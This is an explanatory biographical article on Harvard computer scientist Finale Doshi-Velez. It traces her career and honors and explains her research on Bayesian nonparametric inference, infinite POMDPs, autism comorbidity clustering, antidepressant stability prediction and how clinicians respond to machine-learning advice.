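# Finale Doshi-Velez: career and research from MIT and Cambridge to Harvard's Data to Actionable Knowledge lab

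## Education, posts and honors

Finale Doshi-Velez is Herchel Smith Professor of Computer Science at Harvard University, where she leads the Data to Actionable Knowledge lab (DtAK). Her field is machine learning, the part of artificial intelligence in which programs learn from data. She works on probabilistic models, which attach probabilities to their conclusions; reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which actions to take; and interpretability, which aims to make systems understandable to their users. Most of the applications are medical. She also co-founded CHARM, the Center for Human-Driven AI Research and Methods, which Boles (2026), in *How to reject mediocrity*, describes as a new initiative of Harvard's John A. Paulson School of Engineering and Applied Sciences (SEAS).

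On her website, Doshi-Velez says the current work aims to provide AI support that helps people do what they need to do and be who they want to be. Her example is a wearable device. Software can find patterns in its data that bear on the wearer's health, but "it cannot sleep or de-stress for you", so good advice is only part of the task. In a September 2024 interview for The Harvard Crimson's *Fifteen Questions*, she said she was moving part of the lab from hospital records toward wearables and mobile health, where researchers can reach users without going through a hospital administration. Her website also mentions negotiation in humanitarian crises.

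### From spacecraft to medicine

The dates below come from Doshi-Velez's curriculum vitae, which runs to 2021. The Herchel Smith chair came later.

| Dates | Degree or post |
|---|---|
| September 2001 – June 2005 | Bachelor's degrees in aerospace engineering (with a minor in creative writing) and in physics, MIT |
| September 2005 – June 2007 | Master's degree in computer science, MIT |
| October 2007 – August 2009 | Master's degree in engineering, University of Cambridge |
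| September 2005 – June 2012 | PhD in computer science, MIT |
| August 2012 – June 2014 | Postdoctoral research associate, Harvard Medical School |
| July 2014 – June 2019 | Assistant professor of computer science, Harvard |
| July 2019 – June 2021 | John L. Loeb Associate Professor, Harvard |
| From July 2021 | Gordon McKay Professor, Harvard |
| By September 2024 | Herchel Smith Professor, Harvard |

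She first worked on spacecraft, developing algorithms at NASA's Goddard center in the summer of 2004 to bring them together using as little fuel as possible. She won an award there for the best research project. At MIT she tested fault-detection software for autonomous rovers. She told The Harvard Crimson that she had once wanted to combine satellite data for NASA, and that the mathematics is similar to that of combining sensor readings from a patient. She acknowledged that a common theme is easy to find in hindsight, but the undergraduate classes she remembers as exciting were in probability, machine learning and AI, the fields she went on to work in.

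As a graduate student, she worked with Nicholas Roy in MIT's Robust Robotics Group, according to MIT News' *Four from MIT named to 10 to watch list*. She started her doctorate at MIT in 2005, earned a master's degree there along the way, left for the University of Cambridge in 2007 and returned two years later to finish the PhD. Her Cambridge thesis dealt with a statistical model of hidden features, and her MIT doctorate applied related models to reinforcement learning.

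Doshi-Velez went to Cambridge on a Marshall Scholarship, which the British government awards to American graduates for study in the United Kingdom. Harvard University's *Finale Doshi-Velez* places her at Trinity College from 2007 to 2009. Her CV dates the scholarship to 2007 in one list and 2006 in another, presumably the year she took it up and the year she won it. Her Cambridge degree was a Master of Science, according to both her CV and Harvard SEAS's tenure announcement, *Finale Doshi-Velez granted tenure*, though people sometimes call it an MPhil.

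Toward the end of her doctorate, Doshi-Velez loved her work but doubted that she would look back on it happily if it never affected real life more directly, she told The Harvard Crimson. She talked to 40 labs in health, education, energy and climate, and international development, and a postdoctoral post in health happened to suit her methods. Before starting it, she spent April to August 2012 at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, analyzing cardiovascular risk among healthy women. In the postdoctoral post, at Harvard Medical School's Center for Biomedical Informatics, she looked for patterns of disease in clinical data, supported by a National Science Foundation (NSF) fellowship. She was also working with the computer scientist Ryan Adams at the engineering school, according to Harvard SEAS's *Finale Doshi-Velez named among "AI's 10 to Watch"* (2013), and that school hired her in 2014.

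### Titles and signatures

Her chair has changed often enough to cause confusion. When Harvard's president, Lawrence Bacow, approved her as a full professor with tenure in May 2021, Harvard SEAS called her the John L. Loeb Professor of Engineering and Applied Sciences. According to her CV, that was an associate professor's chair, which she left at the end of June. Associate professors at Harvard do not yet have tenure, unlike those at many American universities. Harvard Kennedy School's profile, *Finale Doshi-Velez*, still lists her as an assistant professor in the heading and a Loeb associate professor in the text.

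Her next chair was the Gordon McKay professorship, which few descriptions of her mention. She still held that title on 2 June 2022, when Ruiz (2022) announced a lecture of hers in *ICBINB Monthly Seminar Series Talk*. By the September 2024 interview she was Herchel Smith Professor, so the last change came between those dates.

Doshi-Velez signed her papers "F. Doshi" until 2008, including her first ones on reinforcement learning. The earliest dated paper in her CV under "F. Doshi-Velez" is a journal article from December of that year.

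At Harvard, she is also faculty director of the master's program in data science, according to Harvard SEAS's *Finale Doshi-Velez*, and she sits on the faculty steering committee of the university's Kempner Institute, which studies natural and artificial intelligence. Kempner Institute's *Finale Doshi-Velez* also lists her as teaching the undergraduate machine learning course and a graduate course whose topic varies. Past topics include reinforcement learning for healthcare.

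### Honors

Most of Doshi-Velez's honors are meant for people early in their careers. The first came in 2013, when *IEEE Intelligent Systems*, a magazine of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, named her one of "AI's 10 to Watch." Senior researchers in universities and industry nominate candidates, and every two years a committee from the magazine's advisory and editorial boards picks ten, according to Harvard SEAS. Everyone on the list had finished a doctorate within the previous five years, according to MIT News. Doshi-Velez had finished hers the year before.

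The Air Force gave her a Young Investigator award, a research grant for early-career scientists, in 2016. In 2018 she received a Sloan Fellowship for promising young scientists, a Google faculty research award, and an NSF CAREER award, which supports junior faculty who combine research with teaching. J. P. Morgan gave her a faculty research award in 2019. She had held competitive funding since graduate school, starting with NSF and defense research fellowships in 2005.

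Doshi-Velez received both of her mentoring awards in 2019. Harvard's Graduate Student Council chose her for the Everett Mendelsohn Excellence in Mentoring Award for her support of graduate students, and SEAS gave her its Capers and Marion McDonald Mentoring Award. In 2020, she received a commendation for teaching the undergraduate machine learning course.

Doshi-Velez won the Computing Research Association's Anita Borg Early Career Award in 2021. According to AIhub's *Sanmi Koyejo and Finale Doshi-Velez win Computing Research Association awards* (2021), the award honors Anita Borg, an early member of the association's group for widening participation, and is inspired by Borg's commitment to bringing more women into computing research. AIhub described only Doshi-Velez's research when it announced the award, though her work for women in the field would seem to fit the award's purpose just as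 well. Her website lists the award as "BECA" and includes nothing later among its selected honors. One would expect fewer honors after tenure, since so many of these awards are closed to senior people.

### Two communities

Most of her work for women in the field was with Women in Machine Learning, an organization with a volunteer-run workshop where women get technical feedback and meet colleagues. She raised money for it in 2008, while she was a student at Cambridge, and helped organize the 2009 workshop. In those two roles she secured $25,000 from industry sponsors, chaired the program and handled publicity. Later she co-founded the executive board, served as its interim co-chair and was its president in 2015. She also co-wrote NSF grant applications that brought in several years of funding, and she set up the organization's finances and computing systems.

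Doshi-Velez organized a workshop on clinical data in 2013 and co-founded the Machine Learning for Healthcare conference in 2016. Many workshops offer little beyond discussion, but the conference has formal peer review and archival proceedings, so a paper accepted there counts as a permanent publication. She co-organized it every year from 2016 to 2020, moved to an advisory role in 2021 and served as president of its board. In her CV she writes that it has become the center of its research community, though she gives no figures to support this. A 2024 Obama Foundation profile, *Finale Doshi-Velez*, lists her as a co-founder of the conference and an adviser to Women in Machine Learning.

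In 2020 Doshi-Velez helped organize a workshop called "I Can't Believe It's Not Better!", on the gap between theory and practice in probabilistic machine learning. Her lecture, which Ruiz announced two years later, was part of a seminar series of the same name, in which researchers talk about beautiful ideas that did not work. Doshi-Velez promised examples from her own studies of interpretability, including some that she could have done better.

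### The ideas behind the research

A **Bayesian model** starts from a probability distribution over what might be true, the **prior**, and updates it with data. The updated distribution is the **posterior**. Suppose that 1 in 100 patients at a clinic has a certain disease, and that a test comes out positive for 90% of the patients who have it and for 5% of those who do not. The prior probability that a patient is ill is 1%. After a positive test it becomes

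(0.90 × 0.01) / (0.90 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 0.15,

so the posterior is about 15%. That figure can serve as the prior for another round: a second positive test, if its errors are independent of the first one's, raises the probability to about 77%.

Real medical data need a longer chain of assumptions. Doshi-Velez described a simple one to The Harvard Crimson, in which a true value exists, the measurement is a noisy version of it, and the true value affects some outcome. She said random noise of this kind is fairly easy to handle. Systematic differences are harder. If one hospital measures something in every emergency patient and another only in patients who worry the doctors, a missing measurement at the second hospital suggests that the doctors weren't worried. A model that assumes measurements are missing at random will misinterpret the gap.

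**Inference** means computing the posterior, exactly or approximately. In the clinic example, this took one line because there were only two possibilities. If a patient can have any combination of 30 diseases, there are 2^30 combinations, more than a billion, and the sum under the fraction bar needs a term for each. Researchers therefore approximate the posterior, either by drawing combinations at random so that likelier ones turn up more often, or by looking for a simpler distribution close to the true posterior. Much of Doshi-Velez's early work was about doing this faster.

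A **Bayesian nonparametric model** lets the number of hidden parts grow with the data instead of fixing it in advance. Despite its name, it does have parameters, with no set limit on how many. To sort patients into groups with an ordinary model, a researcher must first choose the number of groups, say four. One well-known nonparametric prior, the Chinese restaurant process, instead lets each new patient either join an existing group, with a probability proportional to the group's size, or start a new one. In a simple version, the tenth patient starts a new group with probability 1/10 and the hundredth with probability 1/100. Before looking at the data, the expected number of groups is then about three for 10 patients, five for 100 and between seven and eight for 1,000. The data can raise or lower that number.

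In **reinforcement learning**, a program uses rewards to learn which actions to take over time. The rule it learns for choosing actions is called a **policy**. For example, a program might set the dose of a blood-pressure drug every hour and earn a point for each hour the pressure stays in the safe range. A large dose might earn a point for the next hour but none for the three after it, so the program has to learn from its total points, not just the next one. Its policy might be to raise the dose when the pressure is low and falling, and to wait when it is low but rising. Trial and error on patients would be dangerous, so Doshi-Velez has put much of her effort into learning possible treatment policies from records of what doctors have done.

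Doshi-Velez and the computer scientist Been Kim define **interpretability** as the ability to explain or present a system in terms a human can understand. The dosing rule above easily meets this definition. A doctor can read it in a few seconds and object that it ignores, say, the patient's kidneys. If a neural network with a million internal numbers produced the same doses, it would have the same flaw, but the doctor would have a much harder time finding it.

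## The Cambridge and MIT theses: models that set their own size

The Chinese restaurant process puts each patient in exactly one group. This is often too strict, because a patient can have both diabetes and asthma, and a photograph can show a face, a scarf and sunglasses. In *The Indian Buffet Process*, Doshi-Velez (2009) worked on a prior that allows such combinations without limiting the number of features. Her Cambridge supervisor, Zoubin Ghahramani, had introduced this prior with Thomas Griffiths in 2005, but the calculations often became impractical beyond a few hundred observations.

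### The buffet

The Indian Buffet Process (IBP) generates a table of yes-or-no entries, with a row for each observation and a column for each hidden feature. In the accompanying story, the observations are customers in a queue and the features are dishes on an endless buffet.

1. The first customer takes a random number of dishes from a Poisson distribution, which produces whole numbers scattered around a chosen mean, here α.
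2. Customer i walks past the dishes that earlier customers have tried and takes dish k with probability m_k/i, where m_k is the number of earlier customers who took it.
3. Customer i then tries some new dishes, a Poisson number with mean α/i.

Suppose the first customer takes rice and dal, and the second takes only dal. The third then takes dal with probability 2/3 and rice with probability 1/3, so a few dishes become popular and most stay rare. With α = 2, the first customer adds two dishes on average, the second adds one and the third adds two thirds of a dish. The expected total is 2(1 + 1/2 + 1/3), or about 3.7. Each customer still takes two dishes on average, but fewer and fewer of them are new. Knowles (2010), in *Serial and Parallel Inference in Sparse Nonparametric Latent Factor Models*, shows that the total number of dishes follows a Poisson distribution with mean α(1 + 1/2 + … +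 1/N) for N customers. For 100,000 customers and α = 2, the mean is only about 24.

The order of the queue doesn't matter, so a program can treat any observation as the last to arrive. Most of the methods below depend on this.

The table shows which features each observation has, but not what the features look like. In the thesis's main model, every observation is the sum of its features plus random noise. Other researchers had already used the IBP to find protein complexes and explain stroke symptoms. In the stroke study, it separated strokes in the left half of the brain from those in the right.

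### Why inference was slow

Inference means working backwards from the data to the table, and even 100 observations and 10 features allow 2^1000 possible tables. Researchers usually approximated the posterior with Gibbs sampling, which redraws the table's entries one at a time, with probabilities that depend on the data and all the other entries.

There were two main versions, each with a drawback. The "uncollapsed" sampler keeps a specific guess at what every feature looks like. Each step is fast because changing one entry affects only one observation, but a poor guess can take a long time to correct. The "collapsed" sampler averages over everything the features might look like. It gets stuck less easily, but each change involves the whole dataset. The time for a sweep grows with the cube of the number of observations, so doubling the data makes a sweep take eight times as long.

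The thesis counts three new procedures: an accelerated Gibbs sampler, a parallel sampler that builds on it, and a variational method.

### The accelerated and parallel samplers

The accelerated sampler, which Doshi-Velez developed with Ghahramani, keeps a posterior over what the features look like instead of a single guess. To update one photograph, the program subtracts that photograph's contribution from the posterior, redraws its row of the table and adds the new contribution. The posterior already contains all the relevant information from the other photographs, so the program doesn't have to go through them again.

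In the thesis's main model, this is exactly equivalent to the collapsed sampler. For N observations with D measurements each and K features, a sweep takes on the order of N(K² + KD) operations, compared with N³(K² + KD) for the collapsed sampler.

On artificial data, the accelerated sampler took 1.6 seconds per sweep, compared with 90 for the collapsed sampler. On 4,400 brain-wave recordings, a sweep took 22 seconds instead of 31 hours. With 10,000 slices of a piano recording, only the accelerated sampler got far enough to give results. Its advantage was less consistent over a partly collapsed sampler, which needs less computation and had quicker sweeps on two of the five real or image datasets where both ran. The accelerated sampler also loses numerical precision when some measurements vary far more than others, which hurt its predictions for the brain-wave data. Doshi-Velez writes that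 its runs always finished within two hours, but by her own timing of 221.5 seconds per sweep, the planned 500 sweeps of the piano data would take about 31 hours.

Doshi-Velez developed the parallel sampler with David Knowles and Shakir Mohamed, and Ghahramani co-wrote the paper. The sampler divides the data among several processors, each of which redraws its own rows and sends a central processor a compact summary of its evidence about the features. The central processor adds up the summaries and sends back the combined posterior. To keep features matched across processors, the processors pass around a token, and only the one holding it may add a feature. Simply matching features by number often led to "disastrous results".

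Because all the processors work at once, each uses slightly outdated information, and the result is approximate. An extra accept-or-reject step would make it exact. In a test on 1,000 small images, the exact versions took 717 to 1,486 seconds and the approximate one took 179. Its predictions were similar, but it was slightly biased toward finding too few features. Knowles ran the tests on real data. With 16 processors, inference on 57,931 slices of piano music ran 14 times faster. The largest dataset, the source of the thesis's headline figure of 100,000 observations, recorded which of 1,000 popular keywords people had attached to each of 100,000 Flickr photographs. In Mohamed's simulations, adding processors beyond 31 didn't help, because communication took up the time they saved.

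### The variational method

*Variational Inference for the Indian Buffet Process* (2009), which Doshi wrote with Kurt Miller, Jurgen Van Gael and Yee Whye Teh, uses no random draws. It was a best paper nominee at the AISTATS conference. Their program stores a probability for each entry in the table, say 0.7 that photograph 12 contains sunglasses, and adjusts these probabilities to bring the distribution as close as possible to the true posterior. To keep the computation manageable, it treats the entries as independent of one another, a simplification known as mean-field.

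The method also needs a cap, K, on the number of features. The thesis gives the first bound on the harm this can do. Under the prior, the probability that N observations would use any feature beyond the K-th is at most

1 − exp(−Nα(α/(1+α))^K).

For 30 observations and α = 5, the bound on the error is 0.98 at K = 20, which is too high to be useful, but it falls to about 0.10 at K = 40 and 0.003 at K = 60. The true error is smaller than the bound in each case.

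The results depended on the data. On 721 photographs of faces, with a cap of five features, the variational method took about 163 seconds, compared with 464 for an uncollapsed Gibbs sampler, and predicted missing pixels far better. With 25 features it predicted better still but took more than three times as long as the sampler. On 245 sound samples from ten microphones, it was slower and predicted less accurately than the sampler. Doshi-Velez attributes the difference to samplers exploring small problems well but getting stuck in large ones, where the probabilities stored by the variational method leave more room to recover from a bad start.

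On the face photographs, the accelerated sampler fit the training data better than the variational method did, and in less time. Doshi-Velez recommends variational inference only where collapsed sampling is impossible. She also notes that models with a cap on their size often did as well as unlimited ones and were easier to compute, and she asks for tests of where an unlimited model helps.

Another chapter, also with Ghahramani, deals with features that tend to occur together. Doshi-Velez applied one such model to development statistics for 155 countries. The model described Canada and Sweden with only one feature, typical of rich countries. The United States shared that feature but also had others for high private health spending, a large prison population and relatively high tuberculosis rates. This description is more informative than putting the United States in a group of its own. But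 the model predicted missing statistics less accurately here than the plain IBP did.

### Acting without seeing the state

Nicholas Roy was Doshi-Velez's adviser at MIT. In the acknowledgments of her doctoral thesis, *Bayesian Nonparametric Approaches for Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Domains* (2012), she recalls getting hooked by a guest lecture combining AI with probability that he gave in one of her undergraduate classes. She also thanks him for encouraging her interests even when they took her to Cambridge. Ghahramani served on her MIT committee, which connected the two lines of work.

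Before her Cambridge work, Doshi-Velez wrote her MIT master's thesis, *Efficient Model Learning for Dialog Management* (2007). A robot that takes spoken orders can mishear them, so it must decide whether to act on its best guess or ask again. She and Roy published several papers on such problems. In 2008, they and Joelle Pineau let a learning program ask an expert which action to take. The survey chapter *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2012) cites her work with Roy as an example in human-robot interaction.

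The model behind this work is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions and a set of observations. T(s'|s,a) is the probability of moving from state s to s' after action a, and O(o|s',a) is the probability of then observing o. Each state and action also has a reward, and a discount factor makes later rewards count for less. The program never sees the state itself. It keeps a **belief** b, a probability for each state, and updates it after every action and observation:

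b'(s') ∝ O(o|s',a) Σ_s T(s'|s,a) b(s)

The sum is the predicted probability of each state after the action. The factor in front gives more weight to states that fit the observation, and ∝ means that the program rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose there are two doors with a small reward behind one and a tiger behind the other. Neither moves, and both arrangements are equally likely. Listening gives the right answer 85% of the time. After one signal, the belief in the door it favors is 0.85. After a second signal that agrees, the belief is

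0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²) ≈ 0.97.

A third signal that disagrees would bring the probability back to 0.85. If finding the reward earns 10 points and finding the tiger loses 100, opening the door more likely to hide the reward loses 6.5 points on average after one signal, but gains about 6.7 after two that agree. Listening twice is therefore worthwhile if the penalty for listening is small.

### The infinite POMDP

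The update assumes that the states and all the probabilities are known. Earlier Bayesian methods could learn the probabilities, but only if the number of states was given. Doshi-Velez removed that requirement too in *The Infinite Partially Observable Markov Decision Process*, a single-author paper at the NIPS conference in December 2009.

Her prior first gives every state in an infinite list an overall popularity. The popularities are like the lengths of the pieces made by breaking a random fraction off a stick of length 1, then a random fraction off what remains, and so on. With one common setting, the pieces average 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. For each state and action, the prior then draws transition probabilities that resemble these popularities, along with probabilities for the observations and rewards. Under this prior, the program is likely to spend most of its time in a few familiar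 states, but there is always some chance of reaching a new one. The program therefore needs to describe only the states it has probably visited and can lump the rest together.

In the experiments, the program kept ten candidate models. During an episode, it gave more weight to those that had predicted the latest observations well. Between episodes, it drew ten new ones with a method called beam sampling, which repeats three steps:

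1. For each moment in the history, draw a random threshold and ignore every transition less probable than that. Only finitely many states remain.
2. Draw a possible sequence of hidden states that could have produced the history.
3. Count the transitions, observations and rewards in that sequence, and draw new probabilities based on the counts.

To choose an action, the program looked three steps ahead, considering actions and a random sample of the observations that might follow. At the end of each branch, it estimated the value of an action under each of the ten models and took a weighted average. This average is always too optimistic because it assumes the program will learn at the next step which model is right.

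In one demonstration, the program had to cross a corridor of loops, each with an upper and a lower branch. It never learned separate states for the two branches, since the choice made no difference. In a three-door tiger problem, Doshi-Velez kept the reward away from the third door for 100 episodes and then allowed it there. The program's rewards dipped at first, but it soon adapted.

She also ran five benchmark problems, each with 200 episodes of learning and 100 of testing. The two comparison programs in the table were given the true number of states. One used expectation-maximization (EM), which produces a single best-fitting model, and the other sampled models much as the infinite POMDP does. Higher scores are better, but they are comparable only within a row.

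| Problem | True states | States inferred | EM score | Sampling score | Infinite POMDP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 2 | 2.1 | −277 | 0.49 | 4.06 |
| Shuttle | 8 | 2.1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Network | 7 | 4.36 | 1,857 | 7,267 | 6,508 |
| Gridworld | 26 | 7.36 | −25 | −51 | −13 |
| Dialog | 51 | 2 | −3,023 | −1,326 | −1,009 |

The infinite POMDP was outperformed only on the network problem. Guessing too many states made training much slower. On the gridworld, a sampler with ten times the true number of states took 59 times as long to train as the infinite POMDP, and on the dialog problem it hadn't finished after several days.

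I would not read too much into the dialog result, which comes from a problem adapted from her own work with Roy.

  

Two states can hardly represent everything a user might want, so the win may be due mainly to how poorly the other programs had learned after 200 episodes.

### The doctoral thesis and after

In the 2012 thesis, Doshi-Velez tested the infinite POMDP on more problems and with several ways of choosing actions. She also redefined a state as a "way-point", which is whatever the program has to store to predict what comes next and need not be anything physical. Her example is a patient's health. Nobody can say how many states it has, and a program that predicts outcomes well from a few broad conditions may never need to describe the patient's molecules. For many robots, engineers already know what the states are, and she says such flexible methods are unnecessary.

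The thesis adds two models. One learns from an expert's demonstrations as well as the program's own experience. These are hard to combine because experience shows how the world works, while demonstrations show what to do. To connect them, she used a prior that favors simple policies and worlds with few states. The other model, the infinite dynamic Bayesian network, splits the hidden state into several factors, such as the health of each of a patient's organs. She applied it to weather records and neural data from zebra finches, but not to tasks that involve choosing actions.

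She also compared the infinite POMDP with models that summarize the visible history instead of using hidden states. One of these extended work by David Pfau. She wrote the journal paper that followed in February 2015 with Pfau, Frank Wood and Roy. It presents the infinite POMDP and a second nonparametric model, presumably the one based on Pfau's work.

Computing time limited all of this. A full search three steps ahead with five actions and five observations has 25³, or 15,625, branches, so the program sampled observations. Because it used so few models and searched such a short way ahead, it also needed occasional random actions to explore enough. Beam sampling tended to find one plausible explanation of the history and stay near it. The largest problem in the 2009 table had 51 states, whereas by 2012 other programs could plan with tens of thousands if they were given the model. The thesis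 also assumes that the rules of the world stay fixed, a restriction that *A Non-stationary Infinite Partially-Observable Markov Decision Process* (2014) set out to remove.

In 2011, Doshi-Velez and Ghahramani tested people on two standard problems of this kind. When the observations had no meaningful context, people often did much worse than classic algorithms, according to the abstract in the University of Cambridge's *Publications*.

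Doshi-Velez kept using both ideas for years. Her CV lists a paper on restricted Indian Buffet Processes in 2017 and one on partially observed reinforcement learning in 2020. By then, many of her papers on probabilistic models were about Bayesian neural networks, which attach probabilities to a network's internal numbers. In 2022 she and four co-authors returned to the mean-field simplification that her variational method had used. They proved that this simplification makes very wide networks of a certain kind ignore the data.

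## Learning from medical records: autism subgroups and antidepressant choice

As a postdoctoral researcher, Doshi-Velez worked mainly with Isaac Kohane, a pediatrician and informatics researcher who was already studying autism through hospital records. In *The Co-Morbidity Burden of Children and Young Adults with Autism Spectrum Disorders*, Kohane, McMurry and colleagues (2012) counted the other illnesses of more than 14,000 autistic people under 35. About 19% had epilepsy, compared with 2% of all patients at the same hospitals. Bowel disorders were also more common. But such totals cannot show whether the same people had both problems, or at what age the problems occurred.

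### Three small subgroups and a large remainder

In January 2014 Doshi-Velez, Yaorong Ge and Kohane published *Comorbidity Clusters in Autism Spectrum Disorders* in the journal *Pediatrics*. They examined every diagnosis code from birth to age 15 in the records of patients with an autism diagnosis who were at least 15 years old.

Diagnosis codes are too fine-grained to compare directly, since two doctors may enter different ones for much the same ear infection. The researchers merged the codes into broader categories and kept the 45 most common. They divided each childhood into 30 six-month blocks and counted how often each category appeared in each block, which gave 1,350 numbers per patient. These counts distinguish a child with seizures at age 2 from one whose seizures began at 12, which a simple list of illnesses would not.

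To find groups, they used hierarchical clustering, a standard method much simpler than the models in her theses. In its usual form, the program starts with every patient alone, merges the two most similar, and keeps merging until everyone is in one group. The researcher then chooses the number of groups by deciding where to cut the resulting tree.

| Patients | Typical conditions, with the share of the subgroup affected |
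|---|---|
| 120 | Seizures (77.5%) |
| 197 | Ear disorders and infections (87.8%), gastrointestinal disorders (24.3%) |
| 212 | Psychiatric disorders (33.0%) |
| 4,316 | No distinct pattern |

The three distinct subgroups contain only about 11% of the patients. The study found no division among the rest, though people sometimes read it as dividing autism into types.

Across the sample, gastrointestinal disorders and seizures tended to occur in the same people, while psychiatric disorders were not significantly linked to seizures. Both results held in a second sample of 496 people from another region, but this replication did not test the subgroups. The authors suggested that the subgroups might have different genetic or environmental causes, but diagnosis records alone can't show whether they do.

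### What a diagnosis code can show

Someone in a clinic may enter a code only to justify a test that then comes back negative. A child who never sees a doctor about stomach pain has no code for it. Autistic children may also see more doctors than other children, so they have more chances to be given codes of every kind.

Doshi-Velez, Kohane and eight co-authors had to deal with this in *Prevalence of Inflammatory Bowel Disease Among Patients with Autism Spectrum Disorders* (2015). Inflammatory bowel disease, which includes Crohn's disease and ulcerative colitis, is rare in children, so a few wrong codes can distort the rate. They used four sources with different ways of identifying patients: a health benefits company, two children's hospitals and a national autism repository. In every source where they could compare codes, autistic patients had significantly more codes for bowel disease than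 controls from the same source.

They then counted only diagnoses that experts had verified, and found the disease in 7 of 2,728 autistic patients in one population (0.26%) and 16 of 7,201 in another (0.22%). After they adjusted for age, the prevalence was still higher than among controls and in national figures for children. Kohane's 2012 study, which relied on codes, found a rate of 0.83% among autistic patients. It included patients as old as 34, which would explain part of the gap, but unverified codes probably explain some of it too. Even if autism does raise the risk, only about one autistic child in 400 had the disease.

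A diagnosis code for autism can be wrong. For *Electronic Health Record Based Algorithm to Identify Patients with Autism Spectrum Disorder* (2016), Lingren, Chen and colleagues, including Doshi-Velez and Kohane, had clinicians check about 300 records at two children's hospitals. Of the patients identified by diagnosis codes alone, 46% had autism, compared with 86% of those identified by rules that also used doctors' notes. The 2014 study relied on codes, so some of its patients may not have been autistic. But when Lingren and colleagues clustered more than 20,000 patients identified by the better method, they again found a psychiatric group and a seizure group, along with a developmental one.

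Medical records also miss what happens between appointments. In another 2016 paper, Doshi-Velez and her students combined the records of more than 13,000 autistic patients with online forum posts by a similar number of caretakers, who write about daily life as well as the problems a doctor would bill for.

### Will the patient stay on the drug?

At Harvard's engineering school, Doshi-Velez began working with the psychiatrist Roy Perlis and his colleague Thomas McCoy at Massachusetts General Hospital. Antidepressants work about equally well on average, but a drug that helps one patient may do nothing for another. Doctors often have to choose by trial and error, and about a third of patients still have not recovered after trying up to four drugs. The team hoped that a patient's medical record could help doctors find an effective drug sooner.

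Hughes, Pradier and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of a Prediction Model for Antidepressant Treatment Stability Using Supervised Topic Models*, studied 81,630 adults with depression at two New England medical centers. Health records seldom show whether a patient feels better, so they predicted whether treatment would be stable, on the assumption that doctors and patients continue a drug only if it works. They called a treatment stable if the patient kept getting prescriptions for the same drug for at least 90 days, with valid prescriptions covering at least 80% of that time.

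The data for each patient were counts of 9,256 different codes for diagnoses, procedures and prescriptions. A **topic model** reduces these counts to a few numbers. Each topic is a list of codes that tend to occur together, with a probability for each code. Physical therapy, backache and oxycodone were prominent in one topic, which Perlis labeled back or joint pain. The model describes each record as a mixture of topics, say 60% routine primary care and 40% pain.

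An ordinary topic model looks for the topics that best summarize the records. It will always find diabetes and cancer because they fill so many pages, whether or not they affect how someone does on an antidepressant. In 2018, Hughes, Doshi-Velez and others developed an alternative, the prediction-constrained topic model. During training, it must keep its prediction errors low while finding topics that describe the records well, so it favors topics that help with the prediction.

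The final step is a weighted sum. If p₁ to p₁₀ are the shares of ten topics in a record, then

P(stable) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + w₁p₁ + … + w₁₀p₁₀))),

where the program learns the weights w and the constant b. Routine primary care had a weight of +0.7, and primary care with signs of psychiatric evaluation had −1.0. If half of a patient's record shifted from the first topic to the second, the sum would fall by 0.85 and the odds of stability would drop by more than half.

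Surprisingly, patients whose records had more of the topic that Perlis labeled treatment-resistant depression, which includes electroconvulsive therapy, were more likely to be stable (the topic had a weight of +0.3). This may be because people with severe depression under specialist care keep taking their drugs. At the first center, 22% of patients treated by psychiatrists never reached stability, compared with 34% of primary care patients. The main weakness of the measure is that patients can stay on a drug without getting well.

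The predictions were modestly accurate, as measured by the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen stable patient above a randomly chosen unstable one. Guessing gives 0.5. A large ensemble of decision trees using all the codes reached 0.661, and the ten topics reached 0.627. A simple model using all 9,256 codes reached 0.628, so summarizing the codes as topics lost very little that a simple model could use. Results were nearly the same at the second center, whose patients were not used in training, with 0.663 for the trees and 0.619 for the topics.

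The team had expected separate models for each of 11 drugs to do better than one general model, but the separate models averaged 0.647 with the tree method. So the records helped somewhat in predicting who would do well on antidepressants, but hardly at all in choosing which one to prescribe.

In a further test with a similar result, the researchers used the tree models to pick three drugs for each patient, then checked whether the patient had been stable on any of them. This was true for 62.2% of the patients they could assess, compared with 60.2% when they picked the same three common drugs for everyone. They could assess the models' choices for fewer than half the patients, because most had tried only one or two drugs. The general model was of more practical use for identifying patients a clinic could follow more closely from the start. Patients with scores in the lowest quarter later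 needed about one more medication change than those in the highest quarter.

### Advice for 220 clinicians

A better model would only help if doctors used it well. *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021) reports an online experiment from August 2019 with 220 clinicians who prescribed antidepressants, 195 of them in psychiatry. Each chose drugs for 17 invented patients, five without advice and 12 with a recommendation presented as coming from a machine learning model. The researchers had written the recommendations themselves, eight of them right and four wrong.

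Right and wrong meant agreement with five senior specialists, who had scored 24 drugs for each patient as 0 (worst), 0.5 (fair) or 1 (best). A participant got the score of the chosen drug. The recommendations also came with one of four kinds of explanation:

- no explanation at all
- a placebo, which said only that the advice was based on the patient's diagnosis codes
- a feature-based explanation, which showed four items from the patient's history that had supposedly influenced the model
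- a heuristic explanation, which gave prescribing rules from two specialists, such as favoring sedating drugs for patients with insomnia

Without advice, the clinicians averaged 0.357. With advice, they averaged 0.356. Had they always taken the recommended drug, they would have scored 0.667.

| Explanation | Mean score, correct advice | Mean score, incorrect advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
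| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Feature-based | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Heuristic | 0.390 | 0.327 |
| All types together | 0.384 | 0.299 |

Correct advice did not significantly improve the clinicians' scores, but incorrect advice significantly lowered them. Of the four kinds of explanation, only the feature-based kind brought scores significantly below the level without advice, and only when the advice was incorrect. This was awkward for the field because listing the features behind a prediction is one of the most common ways to explain it. The differences among the four kinds were too small to rank them firmly. The clinicians' confidence was about the same with correct advice, incorrect advice or none, so they did not seem to notice the effect on their choices.

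Jacobs and colleagues emphasize the danger of overreliance, in which clinicians accept wrong advice. But participants seem to have lost more points by ignoring good advice. They averaged 0.384 points when given a correct recommendation, though following it would have earned a full point. The study's design may have contributed to this. The researchers labeled each recommendation as the work of a different model to keep participants from forming a general view of the system, so nobody could learn that the advice was usually right.

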